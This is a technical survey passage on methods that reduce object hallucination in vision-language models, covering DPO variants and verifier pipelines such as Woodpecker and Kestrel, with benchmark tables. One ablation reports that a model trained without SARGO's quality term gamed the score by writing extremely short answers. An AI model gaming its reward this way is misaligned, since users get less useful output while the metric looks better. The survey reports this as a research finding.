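Before training, the description with the fork is about seven times as probable as the faithful one. The trained model and the reference model are identical, so both rewards are 0. In outcome A, the log-probability of the faithful description rises by 4 and that of the one with the fork falls by 6. The rewards are then 0.4 and −0.6, a gap of 1.0.

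Outcome B has the same loss, but the faithful description has become less probable too. DPO permits this because its loss depends only on how probable the two answers are relative to each other. The lost probability goes to other texts, which may be worse than either answer. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

### Learning a preference without the image

DPO came from text-only models, and nothing in its formula ensures that an LVLM uses the picture to tell the preferred answer from the rejected one. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this by training Bunny, an LVLM with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without. The model trained without images scored about as well on MMHal-Bench, or slightly better. It had probably learned what wording the preferred answers use, which can raise a benchmark score without improving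 how the model reads a picture.

Their method, mDPO, adds two terms to the loss:

- An image preference keeps the preferred answer fixed and contrasts two images, the original and a random crop of less than 20% of it. The model has to make the answer more probable with the full picture than with the crop.
- An anchor requires the preferred answer's own reward to be positive. In the table above, the anchor adds a loss of 0.51 in outcome A and 0.80 in outcome B, so training now favours A.

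On LLaVA-1.5 7B, ordinary DPO lowered CHAIR-S from 54.7% to 49.0%, and mDPO lowered it to 35.7% with the same data. Ordinary DPO also raised the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 57% to 65%, while mDPO reduced it to 54%. On AMBER, the share of responses with a hallucination barely changed under ordinary DPO (34.7% to 34.5%) but fell to 24.5% under mDPO.

### Why a stronger model's answers can train poorly

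One way to get good preferred answers is to have a stronger model, such as GPT-4V, write or correct them. Yang and colleagues argue that a model trained with DPO learns little from such answers because they are off-policy, meaning that the model would almost never write them itself. An answer is on-policy if the reference model already gives it more than a negligible probability.

Part of the argument concerns KL divergence, whose formula multiplies each answer's new probability by the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability. If the old probability is close to zero, even a modest new one makes this ratio very large. DPO's underlying objective penalises KL divergence, so it discourages the model from adopting such an answer.

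The other part is that DPO's training updates can become very small before the model is likely to write the preferred answer. DPO scales each update by σ(reward of the rejected answer − reward of the preferred answer), which is 0.5 at the start. Suppose the preferred answer comes from GPT-4V and LLaVA gives it a log-probability of −150, compared with −40 for an answer LLaVA might write itself. If training raises the preferred answer's log-probability to −110 and leaves the rejected answer's unchanged, the preferred answer's reward is 0.1 × 40 = 4. The scaling factor falls to σ(−4), or about 0.02, so learning from this pair has almost stopped even though the model is still very unlikely to write the preferred answer.

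Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO can never learn a strictly off-policy answer. That holds only if the answer's original probability is exactly zero, which softmax never produces, so in practice DPO should learn such answers slowly rather than not at all. Their measurements are consistent with this, since ordinary DPO hardly changed the average log-probability of 200 answers that GPT-4V had revised heavily.

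Their remedy, OPA-DPO, makes the corrections more probable before DPO begins:

1. The model answers 4,800 prompts about images.
2. GPT-4V scores each sentence for hallucination and corrects the faulty ones with as few changes as possible.
3. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on these corrections and on reference answers. It uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.
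4. DPO starts from this fine-tuned model, which also serves as the new reference model. The loss includes an image term and an anchor like those in mDPO.

The table shows the contribution of the supervised step and of DPO on LLaVA-1.5 7B.

| Training | AMBER responses with a hallucination | CHAIR-S |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 55.7% |
| Supervised step only | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 23.0% |
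| Both | 11.6% | 13.0% |

Either step alone removed about a third of the hallucinated AMBER responses, and the combination removed two-thirds. Yang and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so less random word choice cannot explain the gains. However, the combined version trains for longer, which may explain some of its advantage. Unexpectedly, the image term also reduced endless repetition, which affected 15.7% of the 7B model's AMBER responses without the term and 0.6% with the full method.

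OPA-DPO also made the model more cautious. On POPE's adversarial questions, its precision rose from 89.1% to 95.6%, while its accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%. These figures imply that the model wrongly answered "yes" to about 3% of questions about absent objects, down from 10%, but recognised only 68% of the real objects, down from 80%.

### AVES-DPO: corrections in the model's own words

AVES-DPO avoids off-policy answers by having the model write the corrections itself. In *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026) first had GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5 7B correct the same 200 hallucinated descriptions, all written by LLaVA. The average log-probability per token dropped substantially from the original description to the corrected one when GPT-4V wrote the correction, and stayed about the same when LLaVA did.

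LLaVA can write a correction in its own style, but AVES-DPO relies on other models to identify what to correct. Suppose LLaVA writes "A brown dog is sitting on a wooden bench next to a car" about a photograph of a black dog on a wooden bench, with no car. The system would process the description as follows.

1. **Scene graph extraction.** A parser turns the text into a list of objects (dog, bench, car), attributes (brown dog, wooden bench) and relationships (dog sitting on bench, bench next to car). The vocabulary covers 148 objects, 38 attributes and 17 relationships.
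2. **Object verification.** Two detectors that accept object names as text, YOLO-World and Grounding DINO, look for each object. If both find the dog and the bench and neither finds the car, these labels are final. When the detectors disagree, two versions of Qwen3-VL, with 30 and 32 billion parameters, examine the image. The system accepts their verdict only if they agree with each other, and otherwise marks the object as ambiguous.
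3. **Attribute and relationship verification.** The two Qwen3-VL models check the details of confirmed objects only. If both reject "brown" and choose "black" from the list of colours, "black" becomes the correction. The system ignores "next to a car" because the car is not a confirmed object.
4. **Self-correction.** LLaVA receives the list of errors and rewrites its description, perhaps as "A black dog is sitting on a wooden bench."
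5. **Enrichment.** LLaVA adds details that it had left out, such as a fence behind the bench, but must not mention the rejected car. The new text goes back through verification. If it contains a hallucination, LLaVA tries again, up to three times for the 7B model and five for the 13B model. The system discards descriptions that still fail.

The enriched description becomes the preferred answer and the original the rejected one. Lim and colleagues built 5,200 such pairs for the 7B model from COCO's training images, then trained the model on them for one pass through the data, using the standard DPO loss and LoRA.

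The checking is strict but imperfect. When GPT-4o judged 500 of the pairs, it favoured the corrected description in 87.1% of cases and the original in 11.3%, so roughly one pair in nine may train the model to prefer the worse description. CHAIR-S after training was 12.2% with both stages of object verification, compared with 16.6% with only the detectors and 19.8% with only the Qwen3-VL models.

Lim and colleagues designed the method to cover attributes and relationships as well as objects, but most of the data concerns objects. For the 7B dataset, the pipeline verified 19,610 objects, 2,562 attributes and 897 relationships. Even so, accuracy on AMBER's relationship questions rose from 58.5% to 66.6% on the 7B model and from 63.0% to 77.5% on the 13B model. The 13B model's accuracy on attribute questions fell by about two points.

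Lim and colleagues label the feedback in AVES-DPO "self", as opposed to feedback from GPT-4V. The label is only partly accurate, because LLaVA words the corrections but two detectors and two LVLMs more than four times its size find the errors. Training transfers some of their knowledge into LLaVA's weights, and the finished model answers questions without them.

### How AVES-DPO compares with earlier methods

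The table gives the CHAIR scores that Lim and colleagues report for LLaVA-1.5 7B. They measured some themselves and took others from earlier papers.

| Method | Training examples | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Origin of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | – | 51.4% | 14.8% | Re-run |
| VCD | – | 53.3% | 15.7% | Copied |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 122,000 | 53.6% | 14.8% | Re-run |
| POVID | 17,000 | 45.8% | 13.9% | Re-run |
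| HALVA | 21,500 | 41.4% | 11.7% | Copied |
| mDPO | 10,000 | 35.7% | 9.8% | Copied |
| oDPO | 19,000 | 34.3% | 9.5% | Copied |
| SENTINEL | 8,600 | 12.6% | 4.0% | Re-run |
| AVES-DPO | 5,200 | 12.2% | 3.9% | Own result |

POVID and HALVA both use GPT-4V to create hallucinated versions of correct answers. oDPO uses object masks to train on individual objects, and SENTINEL intervenes at the sentence level.

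The copied rows are not strictly comparable with the others. Wang, Zhou and colleagues measured mDPO's 35.7% on 300 images with eight prompts, and their untreated model scored 54.7%. Lim and colleagues used 500 images and one prompt. Relative to their own baselines, mDPO reduced CHAIR-S by about a third and AVES-DPO reduced it by about three-quarters, so the difference in set-up is unlikely to explain AVES-DPO's lead. VCD's score is only two points above the untreated model's and comes from a different experiment, so it is not evidence that VCD increased hallucination.

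SENTINEL is the closest competitor to AVES-DPO, and Lim and colleagues did re-run it. The two methods' CHAIR-S scores differ by 0.4 points, or two captions out of 500. On AMBER's version of CHAIR, SENTINEL did slightly better, with 2.9% against 3.3% for AVES-DPO. AVES-DPO reached these scores with fewer pairs, but it reduced coverage on AMBER from 50.5% to 40.8%, so part of its gain may come from mentioning fewer objects.

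When Lim and colleagues gave untrained LLaVA-1.5 7B the verification results and had it correct its own captions, CHAIR-S fell only from 51.4% to 40.2%. After training on verified corrections, the model scored 12.2% without a verifier. Part of the difference is due to a filter that removed LLaVA's incorrect corrections from the training data. The model may also have learned from thousands of original and corrected captions that adding another object is risky.

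Lim and colleagues tested whether the source of the corrections matters by training LLaVA on 5,200 pairs whose preferred answers came from GPT-4V. CHAIR-S fell only to 38.4%, compared with 12.2% for AVES-DPO. They attribute the gap to off-policy data, but the answers may also have differed in accuracy. LLaVA's corrections had to pass repeated checks, whereas GPT-4V was only told to correct and enrich the descriptions. GPT-4V's own captions had a CHAIR-S of 29.0% in the same paper. Running GPT-4V's corrections through the same verification loop would separate the two explanations.

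More data brought diminishing returns. CHAIR-S was 38.6% with 600 pairs, 22.6% with 2,600 and 12.2% with 5,200, but still 10.6% with 10,900.

### Pairs without an outside judge

Two other methods let the model create its own preference pairs without a detector or a stronger LVLM to check them. P2-DPO, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *P2-DPO*, controls how well the model can see the image when it writes each answer. Their premise is that models often attend to the right region but misread it. P2-DPO makes two kinds of pair:

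- For a focus pair, the system uses the model's attention to find the most relevant region. The model writes the preferred answer with an enlarged crop of that region beside the image, and the rejected answer with the region partly erased.
- For a robustness pair, the model writes the rejected answer from a noised image. It writes the preferred answer from the clean image using a form of contrastive decoding very similar to VCD.

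Another loss term rewards the model for assigning a higher probability to the preferred answer in a focus pair when it sees the crop than when the region is erased. On LLaVA-1.5 7B, P2-DPO reduced the share of AMBER responses with a hallucination from 36.4% to 26.7%, while ordinary DPO on RLHF-V's human corrections reached only 34.5%. The size of the gain is uncertain, since another table in the same paper gives 29.3% for the full method. That figure rose to 34.7% without the focus pairs and to 33.6% without the robustness pairs.

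Nobody checks the preferred answers, so P2-DPO relies on the assumption that a clearer view produces a more accurate description. This is reasonable on average, but a hallucination that comes from the language prior could appear in both answers, and the model would then learn nothing about it from the pair. RLAIF-V has the same weakness.

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduce APASI, which keeps the model's ordinary answer as the preferred one and makes a worse copy to serve as the rejected one. It picks an object that often appears with those in the description, such as a chair when the description mentions a couch. The model then writes a sentence about that object without seeing the image, and this sentence replaces one in the copy, usually towards the end. The preferred answer may still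 contain errors, but it should contain fewer than the rejected one.

With 23,000 images, APASI lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 51.0% to 38.1%. Choosing the added objects at random gave 44.4%, so the injected errors work better when they resemble the model's real ones. Replacing the model's own preferred answers with reference answers made no difference to CHAIR-S, which suggests that realistic rejected answers matter more here than perfect preferred ones. Expanding the data to 130,000 images lowered CHAIR-S to 23.2%. AVES-DPO reached a lower score with far fewer pairs, so verified corrections are probably more effective per example.

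### SARGO: rewarding detail as well as accuracy

All these pairs treat an answer as a whole, although most of a hallucinated description is usually correct. *SARGO* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) returned to reinforcement learning to address this and to keep models from avoiding errors by leaving things out. The model writes eight descriptions of each of 10,000 annotated images, and a formula scores each one. The method builds on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which reinforces descriptions that score above the group's average and suppresses those that score below it.

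SARGO's score combines three parts:

- The accuracy part starts at 1. It loses 0.7 times the share of mentioned objects that are absent, and another 0.3 if there is any absent object at all. A description with one hallucination among five objects gets 1 − 0.14 − 0.30 = 0.56.
- The coverage part compares the description with one that the original model wrote for the same image. It penalises the loss of real objects and rewards new ones. A loss also reduces the credit for accuracy.
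- The quality part penalises descriptions that are much shorter or more repetitive than the original model's.

SARGO then distributes the update among the words. It calculates each token's probability twice, once normally and once with the image's annotations and captions added to the input. Suppose a poor description mentions a dog that is in the image and a bench that isn't. With the annotations, "dog" becomes twice as probable and "bench" half as probable. SARGO halves the penalty on "dog" and doubles it on "bench", so "bench" is penalized four times as much as "dog". For a good description, SARGO reverses the weights, and "dog" gets most of the reinforcement. SARGO applies these weights only when the overall score and the accuracy part are both above average or both below average.

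The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B, with greedy decoding for every method.

| Method | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 54.7% | 10.1% | 74.1% |
| mDPO | 48.3% | 8.6% | 72.0% |
| OPA-DPO | 45.7% | 8.8% | 71.3% |
| GRPO with SARGO's score | 44.7% | 8.3% | 77.0% |
| SARGO | 35.3% | 6.0% | 77.8% |

The last two rows differ only in the word-level weights, which account for about half of the reduction in CHAIR-S. Both versions also increased object recall, whereas mDPO and OPA-DPO lowered it. SARGO's accuracy score closely resembles CHAIR and relies on COCO-based annotations, which could favour SARGO in this test. However, the hallucination rate also fell from 30.3% to 15.7% in a separate GPT-4-assisted evaluation of individual sentences.

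An experiment on the 4B version shows how easily a model can exploit such a score. Without the quality part, CHAIR-S dropped to 11.0%, compared with 34.7% for the full method, because the model wrote extremely short answers. Coverage on AMBER fell from 76.2% to 58.0%.

### What tuning does to general abilities

Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for every task, so training that improves faithfulness can damage unrelated abilities. In *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-1.5 7B with DPO on four preference datasets. They tested the results on POPE and on SEED-Bench and MMStar, which measure general visual understanding. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 on POPE's random questions.

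| Preference data | SEED-Bench | MMStar | POPE accuracy | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 30.2% | 86.7% | 77% | 3% |
| RLHF-V | 57.4% | 33.3% | 78.8% | 58% | 1% |
| BPO | 54.5% | 33.0% | 85.9% | 75% | 3% |
| RLAIF-V | 57.4% | 33.1% | 86.5% | 77% | 4% |
| VLFeedback | 56.9% | 32.3% | 74.0% | 48% | 0% |

Chen, Yan and colleagues attribute the losses on SEED-Bench to likelihood displacement, but MMStar scores rose with all four datasets, so training did not lower scores on every benchmark. On POPE, the models trained on RLHF-V and VLFeedback gave almost no false "yes" answers but answered "no" for about half of the objects that were present. The training recipe seems to matter as much as the data. When Zhang, Li and colleagues applied DPO to the same model with RLHF-V's pairs, its average F1 on POPE rose from 85.1 to 86.4.

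Chen, Yan and colleagues keep the language model frozen and train two copies of the connector, one on preferred answers and one on rejected answers. Contrastive decoding then uses the second copy for its weakened run, instead of VCD's noised image. This protects general ability, with SEED-Bench scores staying at 58.6% for all four datasets, but the model again needs two runs for every token.

AVES-DPO raised the 7B model's total score on MME's perception tasks from 1,456 to 1,491 but lowered the 13B model's from 1,528 to 1,364. Lim and colleagues suggest that the larger model became more cautious about questions that require outside knowledge. That could explain why its score for recognising celebrities fell from 168 to 127, but not why its score for reading text in images fell from 133 to 73.

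Other methods improved general scores. APASI raised LLaVA-1.5's score on MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, from 62.3% to 66.7%. SARGO raised MMStar accuracy from 60.3% to 61.6% on Qwen3-VL-8B and from 55.4% to 56.8% on the 4B version, with small gains on MME.

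## Checking answers with external tools: Woodpecker and Kestrel

An external verifier checks every answer, whereas AVES-DPO uses detectors only to build its training data. The first external verifiers for LVLMs appeared in October 2023, a month before VCD.

### Woodpecker's five stages

*Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) combines three existing models: GPT-3.5 for the language work, the object detector Grounding DINO, and BLIP-2, which gives short answers to questions about an image. Suppose an image shows a man in a blue hat with one umbrella, and an LVLM writes "A man in a black hat is holding two umbrellas."

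1. Key concept extraction: GPT-3.5 lists the main objects, here man, hat and umbrella.
2. Question formulation: a fixed question asks whether each object is in the image and how many there are. GPT-3.5 adds questions about attributes, such as "What color is the hat?"
3. Visual knowledge validation: Grounding DINO finds and counts the objects, and BLIP-2 answers the attribute questions.
4. Visual claim generation: the answers become statements, such as "There is 1 umbrella" and "The hat is blue". For an object that the detector cannot find, the statement is "There is no" followed by its name.
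5. Hallucination correction: GPT-3.5 rewrites the sentence to agree with the statements. It also inserts the coordinates of each object's bounding box, so that a reader can check the claim against the picture.

Bai and colleagues describe another early pipeline, in which several captioning models propose descriptions, and a language model checks them with similar tools, then writes the final caption.

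Yin, Fu and colleagues tested Woodpecker on four LVLMs from 2023, with 300 POPE questions in each setting. The table shows results for the random setting. The false "yes" rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 86.0% → 87.7% | 84.0% → 78.7% | 12.0% → 3.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 54.7% → 85.3% | 34.7% → 77.3% | 25.3% → 6.7% |
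| mPLUG-Owl | 62.0% → 86.3% | 94.7% → 78.0% | 70.7% → 5.3% |
| Otter | 72.3% → 86.7% | 91.3% → 78.7% | 46.7% → 5.3% |

Before correction, MiniGPT-4 recognised about a third of the real objects and mPLUG-Owl nearly all of them. After correction, all four models recognised 77 to 79%, as one would expect if the pipeline had largely replaced their answers with the detector's.

Another experiment replaced the LVLM with a dummy model that answered "yes" to every question in the four MME tasks. After Woodpecker corrected the answers, 79.2% were right. The detector supplied most of the improvement in existence and counting, and BLIP-2 supplied the improvement in colour.

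When a model is already fairly accurate, such replacement also introduces errors. LLaVA's false "yes" answers fell from 18 to 5, but its correct "yes" answers also fell, from 126 to 118, so at least eight correct answers became wrong. Researchers call this over-correction.

### LURE and the trouble with rewriting

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023) introduced LURE in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. They trained a second LVLM, the revisor, to repair captions. They took 5,000 images with correct descriptions and had GPT-3.5 add objects that plausibly go with the scene. They then replaced objects with a placeholder if the captioning model had given them a low probability or if they appeared near the end of the text. The revisor, a fine-tuned MiniGPT-4, learned to restore the original description from the image and the altered text. In use, the system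 masks uncertain and late objects in the same way, and the revisor fills each gap or deletes it.

LURE lowered CHAIR-S on all six models that Zhou and colleagues tested. On LLaVA, for example, the score fell from 54.0% to 27.1%, and on MiniGPT-4 it fell from 26.8% to 19.7%. Fine-tuning MiniGPT-4 itself on the revisor's data raised CHAIR-S to 31.0%, so the data alone do not explain the improvement.

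Both systems did worse when the task changed. In *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Classifier-Free Guidance*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked six models for short captions. LURE raised LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 7.5% to 38.9%. All six models ended between 34% and 39%, whatever their original scores, because LURE's revisor turned short captions into long descriptions. When the researchers cut the revisor's output to the original number of sentences, LLaVA-1.5 still scored 18.4%. They could not test LURE on POPE because its output describes the scene without answering yes or no.

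Woodpecker has had mixed results on captions. The table shows results from three groups. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2025) tested two caption lengths in *Self-Correcting Decoding with Generative Feedback for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, and Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations*.

| Tested by | Model | CHAIR-S before → after Woodpecker |
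|---|---|---|
| Zhao, Deng and colleagues | LLaVA | 26.1% → 19.5% |
| | LLaVA-1.5 | 7.5% → 8.5% |
| | mPLUG-Owl2 | 5.9% → 8.0% |
| | InstructBLIP | 5.3% → 8.0% |
| Zhang, Wan and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, up to 64 tokens | 26.2% → 24.9% |
| | LLaVA-1.5, up to 128 tokens | 55.0% → 57.6% |
| Zhao, Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 7.0% → 10.0% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0% → 6.0% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 12.0% → 8.0% |

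Some of these differences are tiny. Zhao, Deng and colleagues ran Woodpecker on only 200 captions per model, so the change on LLaVA-1.5 is about two captions. Still, a pipeline with a good detector should not add objects that are not in the image, and several rows suggest that Woodpecker did.

The rewriting step is a likely cause. In one example from Zhao, Deng and colleagues, a user asked whether a picture of dolls contained a book. Woodpecker correctly changed LLaVA's "yes" to "no", but then described two beds where there was only one. The quality of the rewriter may also explain the different results for Qwen2.5-Omni and GPT-5.5, because Zhao, Yu and colleagues had each model do its own extraction and rewriting. Their version also skips any object the detector cannot find, whereas the original Woodpecker reports it as absent.

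### Letting detections guide each word

MARINE, the method of Zhao, Deng and colleagues, avoids rewriting by giving the LVLM the detector's findings while it writes. The detector DETR lists the objects it sees, and the system puts the list in the prompt after the words "focusing on the visible objects in this image". The model then runs twice for every token, with and without the list, and the system combines the results:

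adjusted log-probability = γ × (with the list) + (1 − γ) × (without the list)

With γ at 0 the list has no effect, and with γ at 1 the model always uses it. Zhao, Deng and colleagues recommend values between 0.3 and 0.7. In that range the formula averages two runs, whereas VCD subtracts one from the other. Suppose "fork" and "bowl" are equally probable without the list, and a list that mentions only the bowl moves "fork" to 10% and "bowl" to 90%. With γ = 0.5, the probability of "fork" is 25%.

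To see how much detector errors matter, they also ran MARINE with COCO's true labels in place of DETR's output.

| Model and measure | Original | With DETR | With true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, POPE adversarial accuracy | 79.0% | 90.2% | 96.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR-I | 4.2% | 3.7% | 2.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5, coverage | 40.9% | 60.7% | 71.0% |
| InstructBLIP, POPE adversarial accuracy | 71.6% | 90.7% | 96.9% |
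| InstructBLIP, CHAIR-I | 3.6% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| InstructBLIP, coverage | 31.2% | 37.8% | 34.4% |

DETR's mistakes lower the POPE score by about six points. The last three or four points are lost because the LVLM answers wrongly even when given a perfect object list. The original column comes from sampling, and greedy decoding alone raised InstructBLIP to 79.8%, so part of its gain is unrelated to detection.

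DETR also has an unusual advantage in this test because it was probably trained on many of the test images and their labels. It learned COCO's 80 categories from COCO's labels, and COCO's 2017 training set includes most of the 2014 validation images that CHAIR and POPE use.

### Redrawing the answer as a picture

DeGF, from Zhang, Wan and colleagues, replaces the detector with an image generator. The LVLM writes a first answer, Stable Diffusion generates a picture from it, and the LVLM answers again with both the original photograph and the generated picture available. If the first answer mentions a fork that isn't in the photograph, the generated picture will probably contain one. Across 1,000 captions, hallucinated objects were more common when the generated picture looked less like the photograph.

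For each token, the system measures how far apart the model's predictions for the two pictures are, on a scale from 0 to 1, and picks one of two rules:

- below 0.1: new logit = original logit + 3 × logit from the drawing
- 0.1 or more: new logit = 2 × original logit − logit from the drawing

The first rule confirms a word when both pictures support it. The second rule uses VCD's formula but replaces the noised image with the drawing.

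On LLaVA-1.5, with captions of up to 64 tokens, CHAIR-S fell from 26.2% to 18.4%, and coverage rose from 58.5% to 62.7%. Much of this improvement may be a side effect of the arithmetic. When the two sets of logits are nearly the same, the first rule roughly quadruples every logit, which makes random sampling behave almost like greedy decoding. This would also explain why CHAIR-S still fell to 21.6% in an ablation that used the first rule for every token, which should have reinforced invented objects because the drawing contains them.

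The POPE results support the same conclusion. DeGF averaged 85.8% accuracy over the three COCO settings, compared with 80.6% for its sampling baseline. Yin, Si and Wang got 85.5% from the same model with plain greedy decoding, though their sampling baseline was about 1.5 points higher than DeGF's.

A more basic limit is that Stable Diffusion is never given the photograph. If the LVLM mistakes a spoon for a fork, Stable Diffusion draws a clear fork. The LVLM then favours the word "fork" with either picture as input, so DeGF confirms the error. A detector run on the photograph might catch it.

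### Kestrel, step by step

In *Kestrel*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) returned to checking the photograph itself, with stronger models and a rule against hasty corrections. Their tool is SAM3, a segmentation model that outlines every object matching a short phrase such as "fork". The LVLM, either Qwen3-VL-8B or InternVL3.5-8B, does everything else. Suppose a user asks "Is there a fork in the image?" about a plate of broccoli with a spoon beside it, and the model answers "Yes".

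1. The model turns its answer into a claim that a tool can check, "There is a fork in the image". It labels the claim as one about existence (the other types are count, colour and position) and names "fork" as the target.
2. SAM3 searches for a fork, counting only matches with a confidence of at least 0.5. For existence claims the system can repeat the search at 0.35. Had SAM3 found anything, the system would have saved the outline, the bounding box and an enlarged crop.
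3. The system puts the findings into words, here that there are no forks, and gives the statement an identifier. For a count it reports the number of outlines. For a position it compares the centres of two bounding boxes. For a colour the LVLM looks at the crop and describes it.
4. The LVLM acts as a judge. Using only the collected evidence, it rules that the claim is supported or contradicted, or that the evidence is insufficient. It must give a confidence score and cite the evidence. Say it answers "contradicted", with a confidence of 0.93.
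5. The answer may change only if the confidence passes a threshold, which lies between 0.82 and 0.90 depending on the type of claim. In this case it passes, and "Yes" becomes "No". At 0.70 the model would have kept its "Yes" and looked for more evidence.
6. The model writes a new claim and the cycle repeats, for up to three rounds. It stops early once the answer is stable and the evidence supports it.

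Of the 9,000 COCO questions in POPE, Kestrel sent 4,978 to a second round and 477 to a third. Accuracy was 87.4% without Kestrel, 89.3% after one round and 89.5% at the end, so the later rounds raised the number of correct answers by about 15. The gain is probably small because the instructions require the target of an existence claim to be the object named in the question, so SAM3 gets the same phrase each round and returns little new information.

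### Kestrel's results

Kestrel raised average POPE accuracy by 3.31 points on Qwen3-VL and 3.03 points on InternVL3.5. The table averages the published figures over the three image sources (COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA).

| Method | Qwen3-VL: random | popular | adversarial | InternVL3.5: random | popular | adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 90.7% | 85.7% | 83.2% | 91.1% | 86.7% | 82.9% |
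| VCD | 91.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 91.9% | 88.0% | 84.9% |
| OPERA | 92.0% | 88.5% | 84.9% | 92.2% | 88.1% | 84.9% |
| Woodpecker | 91.5% | 87.7% | 84.4% | 92.1% | 88.0% | 84.9% |
| DeGF | 91.5% | 86.6% | 83.8% | 92.1% | 88.0% | 84.9% |
| Kestrel | 92.2% | 90.5% | 86.9% | 92.1% | 90.3% | 87.3% |

Kestrel's lead comes from the popular and adversarial questions, especially on A-OKVQA and GQA. It has almost no lead on random questions. There, OPERA beat it on A-OKVQA and GQA with Qwen3-VL, and at least one other method beat it on all three sets with InternVL3.5, though never by more than 0.33 points. On the adversarial COCO questions with Qwen3-VL, Kestrel led OPERA by 0.03 points, or one question in 3,000.

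On InternVL3.5, the four older methods all average between 88.3% and 88.4% overall, about 1.5 points above the unmodified model, even though they work in quite different ways. A shared difference from the baseline, such as less random word choice, would explain this better than four separate mechanisms. If so, roughly half of Kestrel's gain on this model might be achievable without SAM3. Comparing the methods with a greedy-decoding baseline would settle this.

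On the four MME tasks, Qwen3-VL's total rose from 731.66 to 760.00 and InternVL3.5's from 743.33 to 763.34. OPERA reached 743.33 on Qwen3-VL and 738.33 on InternVL3.5. Each task has only 60 questions, and one wrong answer usually lowers the score by five points, so Qwen3-VL's gain of 28 points could come from as few as seven questions. The published table also contains errors. For example, VCD's total on InternVL3.5 is 6.67 points lower than the sum of its four scores.

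In a small human study, Mao and colleagues showed annotators the outputs of five methods on 60 cases. The annotators preferred Kestrel's in 41 and never chose VCD's.

### How much of the gain is SAM3's own accuracy?

SAM3 can answer POPE's questions directly by checking whether it finds at least one match. Mao and colleagues did not include the obvious comparison, SAM3 without an LVLM, but their ablations on the COCO questions offer some indirect evidence.

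| Version | POPE accuracy on COCO |
|---|---|
| Unmodified Qwen3-VL | 87.37% |
| Repeated self-revision only | 87.44% |
| SAM3's visual output only | 87.50% |
| Full method without SAM3 | 87.58% |
| Full method without evidence in words | 88.61% |
| Full method without claim-by-claim verdicts | 89.05% |
| Full method without the confidence rule | 89.30% |
| Full method | 89.45% |

Without SAM3, nine-tenths of the gain disappears. Claims, verdicts and repeated rounds help very little when the model relies only on its own reading of the image. SAM3's outlines and crops also help little by themselves. The model needs the findings in a form it can use, and for a question about whether an object is in the image, the written evidence is SAM3's answer.

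MME shows the same dependence across question types. Counts and positions come directly from SAM3's outlines and boxes, and both scores rose by 11.67 points on Qwen3-VL. Colour descriptions come from the LVLM itself, and the colour score did not change on Qwen3-VL but rose by 1.67 points on InternVL3.5.

Kestrel also brings the scores of its two LVLMs closer together, as Woodpecker did with its four. The two models' scores on the nine POPE sets differed by an average of 0.76 points before correction and 0.25 after. This is weaker evidence than Woodpecker's because the scores were already close before correction.

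These results suggest that most of Kestrel's POPE gain comes from SAM3's recognition ability, passed on through the LVLM. This isn't a problem for users, since an external verifier is meant to supply better recognition, but it makes it harder to tell from the POPE score how much Kestrel's claims and verdicts contribute. If SAM3 alone scored above Kestrel's 89.5% on the COCO questions, the LVLM would be turning some of SAM3's correct answers into wrong ones. If it scored lower, the combination would be better than either part, and the claims and verdicts would account for some of the gain.

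Some of Kestrel's gain may also come from a bias towards answering "no". Its instructions include an optional extra check that runs only when the first answer is "Yes" and tells the model to be conservative. This check can remove false "yes" answers but cannot recover objects the model missed. It would help most on popular and adversarial questions, where false "yes" answers are common and where Kestrel gains most. The published POPE results include only accuracy, which cannot distinguish this effect from better recognition.

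### Over-correction

Mao and colleagues sorted Qwen3-VL's answers into four groups: correct answers that Kestrel kept, correct answers it spoiled, errors it fixed and errors it left unchanged. They describe over-correction as limited, but the accuracy figures show only the net change. On the COCO questions, roughly 1,140 answers were wrong at first, and Kestrel fixed about 187 more answers than it spoiled. That could mean 187 fixed and none spoiled, or 300 fixed and 113 spoiled.

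The confidence rule is meant to prevent over-correction, but removing it lowered the score by only 0.15 points, or about 13 answers in 9,000. This may be because the judge is nearly always confident when SAM3's report is clear. If so, the rule seldom blocks a change and offers little protection when a clear report is wrong.

### Where detectors fail

Every detector trades missed objects against false alarms. Zhao, Deng and colleagues varied DETR's confidence threshold for listing an object from 0.5 to 0.95. As the threshold rose, LLaVA repeated fewer of DETR's mistakes and hallucinated less, but it also mentioned fewer real objects. In a verifier, missed objects are the bigger problem, because the system may then delete a true statement. Extra models can catch some of these misses, as they did for AVES-DPO's data, but running them for every answer takes more compute than running them once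 before training.

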